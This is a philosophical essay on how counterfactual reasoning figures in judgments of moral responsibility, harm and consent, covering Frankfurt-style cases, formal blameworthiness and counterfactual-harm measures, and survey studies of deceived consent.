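The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little consensus. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin says that people who accept Frankfurt's conclusion have fallen for a bad argument, even though she believes that responsibility is compatible with determinism and so might have welcomed the conclusion. Still, Joe's case makes it hard to insist that people are blameworthy only when they could have done otherwise.

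The principle looks stronger for omissions. Bob watches a robbery from his window and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is dead. Bob seems responsible for not *trying* to call, but not for failing to call. Fischer and Mark Ravizza once concluded that responsibility for omissions requires the ability to do otherwise, even though responsibility for actions doesn't. They later withdrew the claim, which faces counterexamples. In one, a lazy lifeguard named Luke lets a swimmer drown. If he had even considered a rescue, a dormant fear would have paralyzed him, but he never considered one. Luke seems fully responsible for not saving the swimmer, even though he couldn't have done so.

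The nurse who forgets a dose when the vial is empty anyway is more like Bob, because the obstacle is outside the nurse's mind. If Bob's case is a good guide, the nurse is to blame for not trying to give the dose, but not for the patient missing it.

### What "could have" means

The second premise is that "could have done otherwise" is a counterfactual claim. This would be true by definition under G. E. Moore's 1912 *conditional analysis*, in which a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they chose to. Later versions mostly replaced "chose" with "tried", because people do some things without choosing to and sometimes fail to do what they choose to do (Kittle, 2023, *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*).

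Keith Lehrer published the classic counterexample in 1968. Someone offers a person a bowl of red sugar balls. The person has a pathological aversion to the candy, perhaps because it looks like drops of blood, and can't bring themselves to choose a piece. It may still be true that if they *had* chosen to take one, they would have done so. The counterfactual can therefore be true even though the person is unable to take the candy.

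In a structural causal model, intervening to set the person's choice to "red candy" deletes the equation through which the aversion controlled the choice. In the model, the person then takes the candy, but only because the intervention removed the obstacle. Similarly, if Black's device works only on Jones's decision, setting that decision to "Democrat" overrides the device, and Jones votes for the Democrat. Moore's analysis therefore implies that Jones could have done otherwise, but only because it leaves out what Black would have done.

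The analysis can also fail in the opposite direction. A good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. The golfer surely had the ability to make it, but it is false that they would have made it if they had tried, because they did try. Philosophers usually respond by distinguishing a *general ability*, such as a skill, from a *specific ability*, which also requires the opportunity to use it here and now. Excuses often appeal to the lack of a specific ability. In an example that Kittle borrows from Ann Whittle, Ben, an excellent swimmer, watches a child drown because someone has tied him to a chair. Ben still has the general ability to swim, but nobody would blame him, because he lacks the specific ability.

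Roderick Chisholm tried to repair the analysis by also requiring that nothing at the time was causally sufficient to keep the person from trying. This gives the right answer in the candy case, but the ability no longer consists in a counterfactual alone. It also implies that nobody could ever have done otherwise if determinism is true, since something would always have been sufficient to keep them from trying. Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that someone is able to do a thing if trying some "practically available" action would lead them to do it. Kittle argues that this doesn't escape Lehrer's objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on abilities notes that the proposal doesn't explain why choosing a red candy is available to most people but not to the person in Lehrer's example.

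Michael Smith, Vihvelin and Michael Fara have defended a newer approach that treats abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Simple counterfactuals therefore fail for dispositions in general, so we should expect them to fail for abilities too. On Fara's version, a person has the ability to do something in given circumstances if and only if they have the disposition to do it when they try in those circumstances. On this view, Black is like the packing material. He would have kept Jones from exercising the ability to vote for the Democrat, but Jones had the ability all along, so Frankfurt hasn't found a counterexample to the principle.

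Randolph Clarke objects that if something outside my control would stop me, it isn't up to me whether I use my ability. Ben also has the disposition to swim, but that doesn't make him blameworthy. Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that the dispositional approach inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems. *Dispositional compatibilism and Frankfurt-type examples* (2008) defends Frankfurt-style cases against Vihvelin's version of the approach.

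Romy Jaster herself holds that a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The golfer meets this condition despite missing the putt. If something like this is right, the second premise is too simple, because an ability is a pattern across many possible situations, which no single claim about what would have happened can describe. Abilities still concern more than what actually happened, but a judge can often learn about the pattern from a track record, such as how many putts the golfer has made, without working out what would have happened on this occasion.

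### Control without alternatives

Even if Frankfurt is right that blame for an act doesn't require an alternative, blame may still depend on counterfactuals. The best-known theory that accepts his conclusion uses them extensively.

Fischer and Ravizza, in their *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000), distinguish *regulative control*, which requires alternatives, from *guidance control*, which doesn't. A person has guidance control over an act if the process that actually produced it, which they call the "mechanism", is the person's own and is *reasons-responsive*. To test whether Jones's mechanism is reasons-responsive, we imagine him deliberating as he ordinarily does, without Black, but with better reasons to vote for the Democrat. If his deliberation would sometimes lead him to vote that way, he is responsible for his actual vote, even though he never had access to the situation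 we imagined.

It is harder to say how responsive the mechanism must be. If it had to act on every sufficient reason, people who knowingly give in to temptation would escape blame. If acting on one reason were enough, the standard would be too low. A thief who would stop only for a shopkeeper in a green hat, and not for a police officer, would meet it. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* makes this point with a shoplifter who meets the standard but doesn't seem responsible on that basis.

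Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the mechanism to *recognize* reasons in a regular pattern, including some moral ones, but only require it to *act* on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. Alfred Mele objected that this is still too weak. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* describes his case of a man with extreme agoraphobia, whom the theory holds responsible for staying at home because a dire enough emergency would drive him outside, even if nothing less would.

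Carolina Sartorio draws a more radical lesson from Frankfurt's case. If Black is irrelevant because he caused nothing, then only actual causes should matter. Kaiserman and Kodsi's *Review of Carolina Sartorio's Causation and Free Will* (2018) describes her position as a new "actual-sequence" view, which bases freedom entirely on the events that actually lead to the behavior. On her version, according to the review *Causation and Free Will*, whether someone acts freely depends only on the causes of the action.

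This view has to explain how an addict differs from someone who takes the same drug freely, when both act on a strong desire for it. Sartorio answers that the causes of an act include *absences* of reasons. The person who isn't addicted takes the drug partly because there is no emergency to attend to. The addict responds to that absence less, or not at all.

But the obvious reason to count the absence of an emergency as a cause in one case and not in the other is that an emergency would have stopped only one of the two people, which is a counterfactual. This reasoning also creates a problem in Jones's case. A strong reason to vote for the Democrat wouldn't have changed his vote, because Black would have stepped in, so the absence of such a reason doesn't seem to be a cause of what he did. In *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom* (2018), Whittle doubts that Sartorio's account is consistent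 with Frankfurt-style cases.

Sartorio uses a weaker test, on which a cause only has to make a contribution that its absence would not have made. A strong reason to vote for the Democrat would not have caused Jones to vote Republican, since Black would have done that. So the absence of that reason can still count as a cause of his vote. This may save the theory, but the test is itself counterfactual. Sartorio deliberately leaves open what causal facts ultimately rest on. If Hall is right that absences are causes only in the sense that effects depend on them, Sartorio's theory still relies on counterfactuals as part of its account of causation.

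### Negligence and the reasonable person

A nurse who forgets a dose never decides to withhold it. The chart shows that the dose is due, but the nurse doesn't look, so this reason to give it plays no part in causing what the nurse does. A theory based only on actual causes therefore omits the important fact that the nurse was capable of noticing.

Legal judgments often depend instead on what a reasonable person would have noticed and done. This *reasonable-person standard* can require something the individual could not have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an emotionally disturbed man whom a mild provocation compels to kill. Criminal law treats him as guilty of murder rather than manslaughter because a reasonable person could have ignored the provocation. A moral judgment might make allowance for his condition.

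"The nurse was careless" seems to imply that a reasonable nurse would have checked the chart, although earlier the verdict appeared to need no counterfactual. But this may just mean that nurses *ought* to check charts. If the ward has a written rule about charts, the manager can apply it without imagining what another nurse would have done. The manager needs the counterfactual more when no rule applies, such as when two alarms go off at once and the manager has to think about how a sensible nurse would have responded.

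### Putting a number on blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how far a different act would have lowered the probability of a bad outcome. Let $a$ be what the agent did, $a'$ an alternative, and $\varphi$ the outcome. The difference the act made is

$$\delta=\max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\varphi\text{ if the agent does }a)-\Pr(\varphi\text{ if the agent does }a')\bigr)$$

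Blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame him for Tom's death, even though $\delta=1$. The formula therefore discounts $\delta$ by the extra cost of the alternative:

$$\text{blameworthiness relative to }a'=\delta\times\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an act to the agent, and $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available act. A larger $N$ makes cost count for less. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

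In one of their examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for each of the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no added downside, $1-0.2=0.8$ for the sixth.

On the nurse's ward, 50% of patients die without the dose and 20% die with it, so omitting it scores $0.50-0.20=0.30$. If giving the dose would have cost the nurse 4 units more than omitting it, and $N$ is 10, the score falls to $0.30\times(10-4)/10=0.18$.

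These probabilities can differ from the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings and so sincerely believes it is safe. The doctor's patient dies from the drug. They would use the probabilities the doctor *should* have had, which builds a version of the reasonable-person standard into the formula.

The formula compares what the agent did with what they might have done, but it doesn't need Pearl's third level. Both of its probabilities are for what happens if someone acts in a certain way, and a trial can estimate them. On the second ward, where the dose saves 50% of patients and kills 20%, omitting it still scores 0.30, because the death rates are the same as on the first ward. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is the probability beforehand that the omission would *cause* a death, is 0.50 there. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner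 therefore call blameworthiness in their sense purely prospective. A judge can assess it by comparing two predictions, without reasoning backward from a known death.

The formula gives an odd result for a Frankfurt-style case. Jones poisons Smith, and if he hadn't, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he caused it and meant to. If Black had a 90% chance, it is 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and compare Jones to a voter whose candidate the army would have installed anyway. It seems much less reasonable for a murderer who knew about Black and was glad of the excuse. Such a murderer still scores 1 for the *poisoning*, because it would not have happened if he had refrained. And if Jones had no reason to suspect that Black existed, he should have thought Black's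 intervention very unlikely, so his score for the death itself is also close to 1.

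## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

A poisoner whose victim never drinks the tea can be as blameworthy as a successful one but has harmed nobody, so harming someone is different from deserving blame. Under the usual definition of harm, the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. The nurse's omission harmed the patient if the patient would have been better off with the dose, and the size of the harm is the difference in the patient's well-being between the two cases. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this account the most widely accepted definition.

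The account explains why death is bad for the person who dies. A painless death involves no suffering, and nobody experiences being dead, but someone who dies in their sleep at thirty would otherwise have had decades of good life. The account also covers lost opportunities. If a clerk loses a scholarship application that would have succeeded, the applicant is no worse off than the day before, but is worse off than they would have been.

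Compensation relies on the same comparison. A driver who wrecks a taxi owes its owner the cost of repairs and the fares she would have earned. Winterbottom (2012) argues in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice* that this is the kind of harm that matters for corrective justice, the part of justice concerned with repairing wrongful losses.

A paramedic who breaks a patient's rib while restarting the heart seems to harm the patient, even though the patient would otherwise have died. Klocksiem (2012) discusses five objections in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, one of which concerns how someone can harm a person while benefiting them. A natural reply uses the common distinction between harm *overall* and harm *in some respect*. The patient is better off overall, but worse off with respect to the rib. Other objections are harder to answer.

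### When the victim would have suffered anyway

The account is in effect a but-for test with well-being as the outcome, so preemption is a problem for it too. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him if he were still alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that it didn't harm him.

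Sometimes the backup is another act by the same person. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg imagine that the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, although he could also have left Batman alone. The counterfactual account wrongly implies that the Joker did Batman no harm. If Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better one, the account also wrongly counts the gift as a harm.

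Neil Feit, following a suggestion of Derek Parfit's, replies that several events can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. Batman would have lived if there had been neither a heart attack nor a cannonball, so the two together harmed him. This reply works less well when the backup never acts. Suppose one mugger robs a victim a minute before a second mugger would have. The second mugger did nothing, so the events that together harmed the victim would have to include something like the second mugger's readiness to strike. It seems odd to count this as part of a harm that the first mugger did alone. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) argue that both Feit's version and a later one by Magnus Jedenheim Edling are fatally flawed.

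Thieme proposes a different revision in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, where judgments of harm give priority to the *relevant* alternatives. If leaving Batman alone is the relevant alternative, the Joker harmed him. Most people probably think about the case this way. But someone has to decide which alternatives are relevant, and knowing what would have happened doesn't settle that.

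### Harming and failing to benefit

In Bradley's best-known counterexample, which Hanna quotes in *Harm*, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker convinces Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

A defender could say that only events can harm, and that not giving a present isn't an event. But Batman's *decision* to keep the clubs is an event, and Robin would have been better off without it. This reply would also mean that the nurse who forgot the dose did the patient no harm.

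Feit has defended the blunter reply that people can harm others by failing to benefit them. A defender can add that calling something a harm usually implies that the victim has a complaint, and that the verdict that Robin was harmed sounds wrong only because he has none. This view is consistent, but it makes harm almost universal. Anyone with savings harms every stranger they could have helped, and no doctor could follow the rule "do no harm".

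Another option, taken by Richens and colleagues, is to compare what the agent did with a *default action*, which need not be what the agent would otherwise have done. If Batman's default is to keep his own clubs, he doesn't harm Robin by keeping them. A shop clerk's default is to hand over clubs that a customer has paid for, so refusing to do so harms the customer. These verdicts are sensible, but only because the default reflects what people owe each other. So two people who agree on every counterfactual can still disagree about whether there was harm.

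### The child who would not have existed

Parfit's *non-identity problem* is about acts that affect who comes into existence. In his example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life, though the child's life is still worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Many people feel that she has wronged her child. But this child would not have been better off if she had waited, because it would never have existed.

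This reasoning also applies to whole societies. A policy of using up natural resources affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a more careful policy. The same problem arises for reparations claims, since few descendants of enslaved people would have been born if slavery had never happened.

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that the girl neither harms her child nor does anything wrong. This keeps the account simple, but the conclusion is hard to believe, particularly when applied to the resources.

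Parfit himself proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This explains what is bad about the girl's choice without implying that she harmed anyone. But then the child has no special complaint, and it isn't clear to whom the girl owed a duty to wait. Parfit's verdict still depends on a counterfactual about who would have lived and how well off they would have been, rather than how this child would have fared.

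### Accounts that avoid the comparison

The simplest rival account compares the victim's condition with what it was before the event. This gives the right answer for a broken leg but not for the lost scholarship. In an example from Johansson and Risberg, Bamm-Bamm is recovering from a long illness when his mother secretly drugs him so that some symptoms become permanent. He ends up exactly as well off as he was before the drug, yet she has plainly harmed him.

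Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman drop the comparison with another level of well-being. On Harman's version, you harm someone if you cause them pain, disease, disability, death or another bad condition. This handles all three problem cases well. The heart attack caused Batman's death, Robin isn't in a bad condition merely because he has no golf clubs, and the girl's child may well be in one. But it is hard to decide which conditions are bad in themselves. Being dead doesn't seem to be a bad condition, so unless death is added to the list separately, painless killing counts as harmless. The account also misses some harms that leave people well off. As Richens and colleagues point out, a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

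Richens and colleagues also argue that an account of harm that uses the word "cause" still depends on counterfactuals, because the formal methods for deciding what caused what rely on them. They are right about those methods, but someone who thinks of causing as physical production can reject the conclusion, at least for harms like a punch that breaks someone's nose. This reply doesn't work for the nurse's case, because physical production doesn't cover omissions.

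Matthew Hanser defines harm without appealing to causes or bad conditions. In his account, a person suffers a basic harm by losing some quantity of a basic good such as health, and a higher-level harm by being prevented from receiving a benefit. Bamm-Bamm suffers a higher-level harm because his mother kept him from recovering. But she prevented his recovery only if he would have recovered without the drug, so the account still depends on a counterfactual.

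Eli Pitcovski bases harm on explanation, using the idea that an event can explain why some state of affairs does not obtain. This raises the similar question of whether such an explanation requires that the state *would* have obtained without the event. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024) argue in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm* that his proposal has problems whichever answer he gives.

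Johansson and Risberg themselves hold that to harm someone is to adversely affect their well-being. They don't analyze "adversely affect" further because they think we already understand it well enough. The Joker's tear gas adversely affects Batman, whatever else he might have sprayed. That seems right, but the analysis helps little with harder cases. To find out whether the missed dose adversely affected the patient, a hospital would still have to ask what the dose would have done.

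It is doubtful that judging a punch in the face to be harmful has to include any claim about what would have happened otherwise. Such a claim is much harder to avoid when the harm is withheld medicine, a lost opportunity or a blocked recovery.

### Measuring counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. Let $a$ be the action, $y$ the outcome that followed, $\bar a$ the default action, and $U$ the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. If we leave out background circumstances and let utility depend only on the outcome, the harm is

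$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P\bigl(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y\bigr)\,\max\bigl(0,\ U(y^*)-U(y)\bigr)$$

For each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have led to, the formula multiplies the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. Outcomes that would have been no better contribute zero. Before anyone takes an action, its *expected* harm can be calculated by averaging the harm over the outcomes the action might have.

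Their main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% survive. If the allergy has nothing to do with a patient's ability to fight off the disease, the patients divide as follows:

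| | Survive with or without it | Survive only with it | Survive only without it | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

Treatment 1 matches the drug on the nurse's first ward. If we count survival as 1 and death as 0, and take no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. A patient who dies on Treatment 2 would have had a one-half probability of living untreated, so Treatment 2 has an expected harm of $0.20\times0.5=0.10$.

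Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. Both treatments gain 0.30 ($0.30-0$ for Treatment 1 and $0.40-0.10$ for Treatment 2), so anyone who only maximizes expected survival will be indifferent between them. To reflect a preference for Treatment 1, they subtract the expected harm from expected utility again, multiplied by $\lambda$, which represents how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. With $\lambda=1$, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

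They also applied this to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. In their model, choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%.

Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested some money, and an AI assistant can add $10 to whatever she gets back. An assistant that penalizes variable returns never chooses to add the $10. It changes the size of her investment or cancels it, depending on how strong the penalty is, because the penalty is the same for losses the assistant causes and losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalizes counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return, and with a large enough penalty it adds the $10.

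### What the theorem shows

Richens and colleagues prove that no *factual objective*, meaning one that ignores counterfactuals, can guarantee that an agent avoids needless harm. A factual objective scores an action using only the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For example, it could penalize deaths after Treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after Treatment 1. A choice is needlessly harmful if another one offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a needlessly harmful choice optimal by that objective, even if the agent were retrained after the change.

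The theorem assumes a default action and at least two others, with overlapping utilities, so that the best outcome of each action is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The idea behind the proof is simple:

1. Construct a situation in which two actions have the same expected utility and the same expected harm.
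2. Change which patients would have done well under the default, so that the first action becomes more harmful than the second. Keep the share of patients who have each outcome under each action the same.
3. Make the opposite change, so that the first action becomes less harmful than the second.
4. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both altered situations, because it depends only on those shares. So it permits the more harmful action in at least one of them.

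This is a real limitation, but the theorem shows only that some such change exists, not that it is likely. The proof also points to a difficulty for agents that do use counterfactuals. The two altered situations produce identical data, as the nurse's two wards did, so these agents need a causal model from a source other than the data. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using an upper limit on the harm when the model is unknown. The survival rates alone give both treatments the same upper limit of 20%, so a cautious agent that knew only those rates would again have no reason to prefer Treatment 1.

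The theorem doesn't establish the process requirement for moral judgment either. A doctor could avoid the harm of Treatment 2 by following a rule to test for the allergy first, without working out what would have happened to anyone.

### Doing without individual counterfactuals

Some statisticians prefer to define harm by averages. Under the *interventionist* definition, a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care, which a trial can establish. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that people who accept counterfactual definitions and people who reject them will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The choice between the two treatments is presumably controversial, because many people would prefer the first even though the averages are equal.

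Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments by how many patients each one harms can lead in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, the outcomes from worst to best are death, infection resistant to strong antibiotics, infection resistant to weak ones, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without. The patients fare as follows:

| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
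|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get an infection resistant to strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get an infection resistant to weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. If a hospital started with no treatment and switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed, it would end up with weak antibiotics, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. If we score the outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5.

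This is a good argument against counting only how many patients are worse off, but it doesn't refute Richens and colleagues. Their formula also measures how much worse off each patient is. As long as the default stays fixed, the formula gives each treatment a single score, so the ranking can't be circular.

### Adding causation and a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues try to fix the counterfactual account by combining the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause with a *default utility* $d$, the level of welfare below which an outcome can count as a harm. An act $x$ that led to outcome $o$ harms a person if it meets two conditions:

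1. The outcome is below the default: $U(o)<d$.
2. For some alternative act $x'$ and some better outcome $o'$, doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

Under the second condition, Batman's heart attack counts as harm because he would have lived without it, if we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. The Joker's tear gas also counts as harm, because the condition allows a comparison with anything the Joker could have done, including leaving Batman alone. Under the first condition, not getting golf clubs doesn't harm Robin, since he had no reason to expect any. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are a normal part of a waiter's income, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

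They add a third condition for *strict* harm: the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse. Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary vehicle and swerves into a fence instead, which injures its driver, Bob, less than the collision would have. If the car's only options were to swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob claims he could have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we include alerting him as an option, the harm is strict.

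The two treatments cause different amounts of harm under this definition. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern take being cured as the default and compare all the options at once. Treatment 2 causes the death of every patient who dies on it, including those who would have died of the disease anyway, so it harms 20%. Of the 20% who die on Treatment 1, four fifths would have survived on Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16%. Richens and colleagues object that medicine doesn't normally measure harm this way, since Treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without treatment.

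Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. By the same reasoning, the nurse would have harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues avoid this by letting the default depend on the question. The default is treatment for a doctor who ignores a duty to treat, and doing nothing for a bystander.

That flexibility is useful because a default *utility* belongs to the patient and doesn't distinguish between the people who might have helped. If the patient's death is below the default and the nurse harmed the patient by not giving the dose, then so did the hospital's gardener, who could also have come in and given it. Beckers and colleagues could leave the gardener out of the model, but then the moral distinction between the nurse and the gardener would come from the choice of model.

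Richens and colleagues raise a related objection with the example of a drowning soldier. His officer decides not to try to rescue him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills him. If the officer had tried, the first sharpshooter would not have fired, but a second would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer therefore counts as having harmed him, even though the officer could not have kept him alive.

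Neither definition counts Parfit's child as harmed. Both require a better outcome for the same person, and if the girl had waited, this child would not have existed and so would have had no outcome.

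## Consent and what a person would have chosen

A surgeon who repairs a patient's knee after the patient has refused the operation may leave the patient better off than they would have been without it. If so, the surgeon has done no harm overall on the counterfactual comparative account. But the surgeon has still wronged the patient by operating without consent. Valid consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise violate a person's rights.

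*Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) describes the standard view that people must give consent knowingly, competently and freely. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, but either way it is an actual state or act, and the definition contains no counterfactual. Counterfactuals become relevant when someone has to decide whether a lie left a person too poorly informed to consent, whether a proposal left them unable to consent freely, or how to treat a patient who can't consent.

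### Lies about deal-breakers

Aisha asks a friend to let her dog into the friend's apartment. The friend loathes Chihuahuas, so Aisha says that hers is a Great Dane, and the friend hands over the key. When the friend comes home to a Chihuahua, Aisha can hardly reply that the friend agreed to admit her dog. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that lies void consent to sex in the same way:

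1. Having sex with someone without that person's valid consent is seriously wrong.
2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex lacks that person's valid consent.
3. So deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong.

The conclusion covers everyday lies about a job or a romantic intention, but only if they hide a *deal-breaker*, a feature of the encounter that makes the other person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. Pretending to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation doesn't count if the truth would have made no difference later.

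In one of Dougherty's cases, Victoria wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and animals. Chloe, a soldier who likes animals only for eating or hunting, poses as an animal-loving humanitarian. Many people would say that Victoria still consented. On their view, Chloe lied about side issues, while someone who impersonates a person's partner lies about something central. Dougherty answers that outsiders are not entitled to decide which features are central to Victoria's sex life. If Victoria decides, the central features are presumably the ones that settle her choice, which include every deal-breaker.

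He also proposes the *Intentions Thesis*, which holds that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. Intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who plans to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy a rabid one, even if rabies never crosses their mind.

If this is right, Victoria's consent is void because of a limit on what she actually intended, and the fact that she would have refused if she had known is only evidence of that limit. But when she has never thought about a feature, it is hard to say what the limit is, other than that she would have refused if she had known about the feature. Dougherty himself says that people consent to an event only if they would still go along with it if they were aware of any of its features.

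Asking whether a person would have refused if they had known the details can give the wrong answer about consent. Suppose a detailed description of a routine operation would frighten a patient into refusing it, though the patient has no objection to anything the surgeon will do. The patient would have refused if they had known the details, but only because hearing them would have been frightening.

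A more common objection concerns trivial deal-breakers. Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that Stalin once owned them, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney didn't validly consent. He thinks we hesitate to say so because Candace's ignorance fully excuses her. If Candace had known that Stalin owned the skis and how Courtney felt about that, she would have been acting like Aisha. This is a good reply about blame, but his view implies that many ordinary agreements are void without anyone knowing it.

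Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, points out that the argument applies beyond sex, so that any lie about a deal-breaker voids consent. He finds this troubling because deception helps to smooth social relations. For example, a dinner guest who falsely praises the host's cooking would be in the house without valid consent if the host would never have let in someone who admitted disliking it.

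Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa, in *Not What I Agreed To*, keep the distinction between serious and minor lies by asking what the agreement covered. On their view, a person whose partner secretly removes a condom has given valid consent, but not to the act that took place. After a white lie, the act is still one the person agreed to. Conventions about meaning help determine what an agreement covers. The paper compares four cases, ranging from serious lies to trivial ones, and in each the deceived person would have refused if they had known the truth. If only some of these lies make the sex nonconsensual, then whether the person would have refused can't be what determines consent.

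### What most people say about deceived consent

Sommers tested whether the public shares the standard view. In each of about twenty short stories, one person has a condition for agreeing to something, another lies about whether it is met, and the first then agrees. Online participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the first person had consented.

In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank tells her he is single. Of 100 participants, 32 gave the maximum rating for consent and only 12 rated it below the midpoint. They weren't excusing Frank, whose behavior they rated 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Average ratings for several of the stories were:

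| What the lie was about | Consent (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner is married | 77 |
| Whether insurance covers elective ankle surgery | 67 |
| What police officers are searching for | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 73 |
| Whether a house has termites | 73 |
| Whether a sexual partner has HIV, which he then transmits | 49 |

In a nationally representative sample, most people again saw consent in the first five stories, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between them.

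To check whether participants meant only that the person had said yes, Sommers compared the lie about marriage with a threat to spread an embarrassing secret. A pilot group had rated the two about equally wrong. Both victims say yes, but consent ratings averaged 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat.

In another experiment, a surgeon fixes a patient's bunion while she is under anesthetic for something else. She had said she would refuse if her insurance didn't cover it, and it doesn't. Participants' ratings of her consent averaged 42 when the surgeon lied about the coverage and she agreed, and 8 when he told her the truth and operated even though she refused. They also thought the lying surgeon deserved less punishment for operating. So participants gave some weight to an agreement based on a lie, but 42 is below the midpoint, and 60% of those who judged that case would still have found the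 surgeon liable for battery.

Most people think some lies void consent. When a man poses as his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, ratings of consent averaged only 26. To find out why, Sommers gave 604 people stories that separate two explanations. In one story, Brett volunteers for a demonstration exam because he wants to help medical students learn. The professor lies either about whether the exam will teach them anything or about which part of Brett's body it will involve. Participants thought the first lie concerned something more important to Brett, but saw less consent after the second. The same pattern appeared in stories about a tattoo and a purchase.

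Most people therefore seem to ask whether the lie changed what kind of act took place, and give less weight to what the truth would have meant to the victim. But it isn't clear how to identify an act's "essence". *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) notes that testing this explanation requires a measure of essence that doesn't rely on judgments of consent.

*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) found that participants were less likely to accept a person's consent if the person lacked the capacity to make autonomous decisions, but not if the person had that capacity and failed to use it.

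None of this refutes Dougherty, since most people could be wrong. But it matters when scoring a person's or a language model's verdicts about consent, because Dougherty's standard and the popular one lead to opposite answers about Ellen.
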